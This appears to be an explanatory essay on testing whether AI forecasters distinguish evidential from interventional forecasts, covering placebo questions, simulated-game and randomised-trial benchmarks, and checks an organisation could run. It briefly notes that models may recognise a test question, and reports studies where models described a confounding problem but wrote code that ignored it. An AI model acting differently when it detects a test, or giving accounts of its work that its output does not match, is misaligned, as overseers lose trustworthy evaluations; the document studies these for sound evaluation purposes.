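| Who decides on the replacement | Earlier trouble, evidential | Survival, evidential | Survival, interventional |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's board, for its own reasons | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.725 |
| A coin | 0.50 | 0.725 | 0.725 |
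| A regulator that orders it at every firm | 0.50 | 0.725 | 0.725 |

An evidential forecaster should give a higher chance of survival when a coin toss decides, while an interventional forecaster should give the same chance in all three cases. A model that answers 0.59 in all three is wrong as either kind of forecast. It is repeating the survival rate in the records without accounting for how the decision was made.

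The regulator in the table has to treat all firms alike. If it ordered replacements only at firms in trouble, receiving the order would reveal the trouble, and both forecasts for such a firm would be 0.50.

Survival forecasts may also differ for a legitimate reason, since a chief executive imposed by a regulator may have less authority. The question about earlier trouble avoids this complication, because that lack of authority cannot have caused trouble before the appointment.

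### Placebos and outcomes the action cannot affect

Some changes in a forecast come from the wording of the question. To detect them, the tester can add a placebo condition, which replaces the action with an irrelevant one, such as the board choosing a new letterhead, and check that the forecast hardly changes.

One placebo is not enough, because any condition can be worded in many ways. "The board dismisses its chief executive" sounds more alarming than "the board appoints a new chief executive", so a test that used only one of them might measure the effect of the tone rather than the effect of the change. *Compared to What?* (2026) points out that if different wordings of the same change produce different answers, the effect of the change has no single value. A tester can specify the change more exactly, or use many wordings and check that the result is stable.

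Another test is to ask a model about a future event that the action cannot affect but that has the same hidden cause as the action. Suppose an auditor will report next month on whether the firm paid its suppliers late last quarter. As in the earlier example, 90% of troubled firms and 10% of healthy ones paid late. The evidential forecast that the auditor will find late payments is 0.74 if the firm replaces its chief executive and 0.26 if it does not. The interventional forecast is 0.50 either way. This looks like an ordinary forecasting question, so a model is less likely to identify it as a test.

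The tester has to ask about an outcome connected with the hidden cause. If the tester asked about next month's weather, neither kind of forecast should change, so the answers could show whether the model is careless but not which kind of forecast it gives.

### Why consistency checks miss the difference

One check of conditional forecasts in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* asks for the probability of P, the probability of Q given P, and the probability that both happen. The third must equal the product of the first two. Otherwise, a trader could profit from the forecasts whatever happened. The check assumes the evidential reading, because the trader's bet on Q given P is void if P does not happen, as in a conditional market.

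As with the weighted-average check from the same paper, the firms' evidential forecasts pass and their interventional forecasts generally fail. But neither passing nor failing establishes which kind of forecast a model gives. A careless evidential forecaster could fail. A model that gave 0.725 for survival after a replacement, and half of that, 0.3625, for a replacement followed by survival, would pass, although the correct chance of both is 0.295. The check only compares a model's answers with one another, whereas the two kinds of forecast differ in how they respond to the reason for the action.

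### Forked games in ForecastBench-Sim

Interventional forecasts are hard to test against real-world outcomes because each firm either replaces its chief executive or doesn't, so only one of the two outcomes can be observed. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) avoids this problem by using Freeciv, a strategy game in which several civilisations build cities, develop technology and fight. A forecaster reads a report of about 300 lines on the state of a game at turn 60, then answers questions about later turns, such as whether a civilisation will have more than 25 cities at turn 240. The computer then continues the game, so the answers are available immediately.

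The benchmark has three kinds of questions. Unconditional questions ask for P(Y). Observational questions ask for P(Y | X), which the researchers could measure by playing many games and counting how often Y follows X. Interventional questions ask for P(Y | do(X)). To score these forecasts, the researchers copy the saved game, change one thing in the copy, play it on and compare the forecast with the outcome.

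Lee and colleagues tried two interventions, switching a civilisation's government to a republic and adding 500 gold to its treasury. They asked nine models for a forecast before and after telling them of the change, and scored both forecasts against what happened in the altered game. Every model's average score improved after it was told of the change, by 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold.

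Lee and colleagues also ran a placebo test on another model, Claude Opus 4.5. Its Brier penalty was 0.169 at baseline and 0.165 when the prompt contained a condition that changed nothing. The penalty rose to 0.360 when the condition was the switch to a republic. They conclude that the model was responding to the intervention, not merely to an "if" in the question.

The penalty can double even when the gains are always positive if the altered games were harder to predict. Suppose a model gives a civilisation a 0.2 chance of passing 25 cities. In the original game the civilisation falls short, so the penalty is 0.04. In the altered game it succeeds, so the same forecast would get a penalty of 0.64. If information about the change leads the model to raise its forecast to 0.4, the penalty is 0.36 instead. This is a gain of 0.28, although the penalty is still much higher than in the original game.

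This explanation works only if the baseline of 0.169 comes from the original games, and the paper does not specify which games the baseline comes from. If it comes from the altered games, taking the change into account made Opus 4.5's forecasts worse. Always answering 0.5 would have given a penalty of 0.25. The placebo test is good evidence that the model reacted to the intervention, but not that it reacted correctly.

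The gains also do not show which kind of forecast the nine models gave. In an ordinary game, a civilisation that becomes a republic may already be ahead in science. A model that took the switch as a sign of such an advantage might move its forecast in the right direction for the wrong reason. To check for this, one would compare each forecast with both P(Y | X) and P(Y | do(X)), but Lee and colleagues have not yet released the observational questions. So nobody has yet tested on this benchmark whether models confuse the two probabilities.

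Such a test would probably have to hide part of the report, because a forecaster who can see each civilisation's technology, treasury and history already knows many of the possible confounders. Lee and colleagues also suggest playing each altered game many times with different random numbers, so that they can score forecasts against how often an outcome occurs, instead of against a single result that may be due to chance. They describe their current interventions as demonstrations, not a full benchmark.

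### New settings in WhatIf-Bench

WhatIf-Bench, by Ashok and colleagues, is much larger, with 37,665 simulated forecasting tasks. In "Replay" tasks, the future settings repeat an earlier change, while in "Novel" tasks they go beyond anything in the history.

Skill here means the percentage improvement over a forecast that repeats the last value. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 72.5% overall and Gemini 3.1 Pro 70%, compared with 61–65% for the best specialised forecasting models. Across all models, skill was 48–85% on Replay tasks but −7% to 50% on Novel ones. Linear regression fell the most, from 49% to −7%. Novel tasks were harder when several settings changed together, and easier when the history contained more changes.

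These are interventional forecasts, but the benchmark cannot detect a model that gives evidential ones, because the two forecasts are the same here. Somebody imposes the settings from outside, so no hidden cause links them with the outcome. The poor scores on Novel tasks show that models have trouble extending a known relationship to new values. A board considering an unusually drastic step would face that problem even if its AI advisor handled confounding correctly.

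### Predicting the results of randomised experiments

A model's interventional forecasts can be tested against the results of randomised experiments on people. Gui and Toubia summarise early work by Hewitt and colleagues (2024), who used GPT-4 to predict the effects in 70 American studies. The predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects but were systematically too large, so their typical error was high compared with that of human forecasters.

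Newer models are better at forecasting the size of effects. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the plans that economists had registered before running their studies, nearly all of which were randomised trials. The models forecast the effects that the studies would report, without access to the web. Vivalt converted the units to standard deviations (SD) of the outcome.

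On 862 questions from papers released in or after May 2026, GPT-6 Astra had a median error of 0.053 SD, compared with 0.082 SD for forecasting the average effect from the other papers. Astra's mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always forecasting no effect and 0.030 for the older GPT-5.1. The models' 80% intervals contained the true result about 80% of the time, and their errors were larger where they gave wider intervals.

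This is the strongest evidence so far that models can forecast the effects of actions that they have not seen tested. But each plan describes a trial in which treatment is assigned at random, so the evidential and interventional forecasts agree. A model could do well on all 862 questions and still give a board the evidential forecast when the board asks an ordinary question about its own plans.

Researchers sometimes estimate effects indirectly, by having a model imitate people in each group of an experiment and comparing the answers. Li and Ji (2026) tested this method in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, using an experiment with 59,508 people in 62 countries and 11 messages about climate change. Three small, older models matched individual answers almost as well as simple regressions did, with average errors of 24–26 points out of 100, compared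 with 23–24 for the regressions. But their errors in estimating the messages' effects were 8.7–9.4 points, about twice the regressions' 4.3–4.4.

For people who saw no message, the most realistic answers came from a prompt that gave the model examples of similar respondents. But that prompt increased the error in estimated effects in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. The models also exaggerated the link between belief and action, with a correlation of 0.39 compared with 0.11 among real people. Checking only whether simulated customers sounded real would have told an organisation little about whether it could trust the simulated effects.

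### Results the model may already know

The best-known conflicts between observational data and trials make poor tests. A model that forecasts no heart benefit from hormone therapy may have reasoned about confounders, or it may just remember the Women's Health Initiative trial. Remembering the trial is a good way to advise a patient, but it isn't evidence of how the model would handle an action nobody has tried.

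*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) compared models told to ignore what they know with models that didn't know the outcome, and found that the instruction is not an adequate substitute for not knowing it. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) examined forecasts of how much companies would invest. The part of the forecasting skill that came from memorised results disappeared for periods after the model's training data ended, but some real skill remained.

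Vivalt therefore used only papers whose results first became public after a model's training data ended. Vivalt also had the models report any results they recalled. They reported none for the papers in the study, but did recognise some from papers that Vivalt had excluded because of earlier publicity. The date restriction made the sample small, with only 21 papers recent enough to test Astra.

### Causal-reasoning benchmarks

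Invented problems keep a model from relying on results it remembers. In 2023, Jin and colleagues released CLadder, a set of about 10,000 questions that a program generated from causal diagrams. Each question gives the diagram and the probabilities and asks about an association, an intervention or a counterfactual. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), a re-examination of the benchmark, counts ten types of question, including back-door adjustment. It explains that earlier tests used everyday examples and so could not separate causal reasoning from knowledge of familiar causes. The best models of 2023 made systematic errors on interventions and counterfactuals.

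Another benchmark, Corr2Cause, tests whether models can tell which causal claims follow from a list of correlations. According to *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, 17 models did little better than chance. Models trained on such problems scored well until the researchers renamed the variables, which suggests that they had learned the wording of the questions. Lin and colleagues found a similar sign of memorisation in school maths. Most of the models they tested solved the original problems more often than they could change a problem, undo the change and return to the same answer.

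A model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning or a wrong one through an arithmetic error. *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025) therefore uses a grader that checks each solution for mistakes in the derivation, such as ignoring an intervention, and disregards arithmetic errors. Most benchmarks don't check reasoning this closely. A survey by Zhao, Yan and Hu (2026), in *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models*, finds that tests of interventions described in ordinary language are still scarce, and that multiple-choice questions may let models succeed through superficial shortcuts.

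Good causal reasoning also needs correct facts. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) proves that even with the right causal diagram, a model's interventional forecasts are not guaranteed to be correct if it is wrong about how often things occur together. For example, a model that reasoned perfectly but put the share of firms in trouble at 70% would give an interventional forecast of 0.635 for replacement, which is closer to the evidential 0.59 than to the correct 0.725. A tester who looked only at this number would probably misdiagnose the error. The question about earlier trouble would reveal it, because the model would answer 0.70 in both conversations.

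### What models do when the user asks loosely

CLadder announces that it is a causal problem. Users rarely do, and two studies from 2026 suggest that this matters a great deal.

Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, asked 11 models to write programs that predict risk from records. In one task, child-welfare workers are deciding which reports of possible neglect to investigate, so they need to know how likely a child is to come to harm if nobody steps in. But some of the children in the records received help. A program trained on all of them predicts harm under past decisions, so children whom the help protected look safe. The pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low-risk had the same flaw.

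The table shows how often the models handled this correctly when the prompt gave no hint. The last column shows how often the newer models mentioned the problem in their explanation but wrote a program that did not deal with it.

| Task | Correct, six earlier models | Correct, five newer models | Mentioned but not fixed, newer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child welfare | 0% | 23% | 57% |
| Healthcare | 0% | 2% | 40% |
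| Employment | 20% | 78% | 14% |

When the prompt stated what to predict, what to assume and how to do it, 99–100% of the programs were correct. The newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, needed only a description of the intervention and of how people would use the predictions. So the models could write correct programs, but mostly did so only when something in the request called for it.

Even the programs that Zhang and Coston count as correct depend on the assumption that the records include every confounder. The usual solution is to train only on people who received no help, which works if that assumption holds.

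Users may not notice which kind of forecast a model gives. Zhang and Coston cite an experiment in which researchers secretly gave AI agents random preferences about how to analyse data, and expert analysts went along with those preferences in 86% of choices.

Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.5, six business scenarios in which a correlation was too weak to support a causal conclusion. The models withheld causal judgement in 92–100% of their answers when asked for an academic assessment, but in only 7–18% when asked for practical advice about the same figures. Only one of 200 answers to prompts requesting a concrete recommendation or a justification for one showed this caution. Asking the model to reconsider "from the perspective of causal relationships" restored it in 71–100% of cases.

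Okumura measured whether the models expressed doubt, not whether their advice was wrong, and a manager who has to decide today may reasonably want a best guess. The request to reconsider also revealed what the tester was looking for. Still, both studies indicate that a model's score on explicit causal questions is an upper limit on how well it separates the two forecasts in everyday use, where it can do far worse.

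### Answers to Newcomb-like questions

Researchers have also tested which decision theory models follow. Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) wrote questions about situations in which a decision-maker faces a good predictor or a copy of itself. According to *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, they found that more capable models were more likely to take one box in Newcomb's problem.

The DTBench benchmark now has 407 questions with correct answers, such as what EDT recommends in a given case, and 130 about the model's own attitudes. Epoch AI notes that guessing would get 40% of the first group right. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 got 98%. The strongest models understand the difference between the theories.

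A model can take one box in Newcomb's problem without following EDT everywhere. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* describes an informal test from early 2026 in which all seven models took one box. Six of the seven also answered the smoking lesion problem, and all six chose to smoke, which both causal and functional decision theory recommend. When the million dollars in Newcomb's problem was reduced to $1,001, two of the models switched to taking both boxes. The test used few prompts, and both puzzles are famous enough for the models' training data to include many discussions of them.

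Training can also change a model's attitude toward EDT and CDT. In *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, researchers trained the model Kimi K2.6 on games against copies of itself. They scored each answer against other answers to the same prompt, and defecting always earned at least one point more than cooperating. After training, the model was 3.4 times as likely to call CDT the correct theory. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers changed from EDT to CDT and two changed from CDT to EDT. The training games were deliberately simple, and the effect in ordinary training could be much smaller.

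These results bear only indirectly on forecasts. A model can favour one-boxing and still give a board the forecast that replacement would raise an average firm's chance of survival to 0.725. The smoking lesion puzzle is the closest to the board's question, and models handle it well, but they are told that a lesion causes both the smoking and the cancer. A board that asks about its chief executive will not usually mention the confounder, and may not know there is one.

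### Checks an organisation could run

An organisation that wants to deploy an advisor should test it on requests worded as its own users would word them, without "causal", "do" or any other hint. It can then repeat the cases with the hints. A large gap between the two sets of answers would mean that the organisation could improve the advice simply by adding the hints to every request.

The advisor should also state its assumptions, and the tester should check that the forecast depends on them. If the advisor names hidden trouble as the main confounder, the tester can tell it that the firm has no such trouble and see whether the forecast changes. Reading the explanation is not enough, because in Zhang and Coston's results many answers described the problem correctly but left it out of the calculation.

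Asking for both forecasts together allows further checks. They should be equal if a coin flip determines the decision or if the advisor has information on every confounder. If they differ, the advisor should be able to name something that influences both the action and the outcome. An advisor that always gives two different numbers may only have learned that users expect them to differ.

Some test cases should lack the data needed for a precise answer. If the records don't include whether a firm was in trouble, they show only that survival after a replacement would lie between 0.295 and 0.795. An advisor without other evidence should then either report a range or decline to give a precise effect. The organisation should mix these cases with ones that a trial has settled, so that an advisor can't pass by always declining.

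The final check is to record interventional forecasts before a trial and score them when the results arrive. If coin tosses decided which firms replaced their chief executive, a forecast of 0.725 would beat one of 0.59 by an average of about 0.018 per firm on the Brier score. Chance would give that difference a standard deviation of about 0.12 across firms, so it would take about 175 replacements before the average advantage was twice its standard error. A clinic that randomises its reminder letters could collect that many results in a week, but no board could collect that many on replacing chief executives. For rare decisions, an organisation has to rely mainly on questions about the past, where the two kinds of forecaster differ by 30 percentage points and there is no wait for an outcome.
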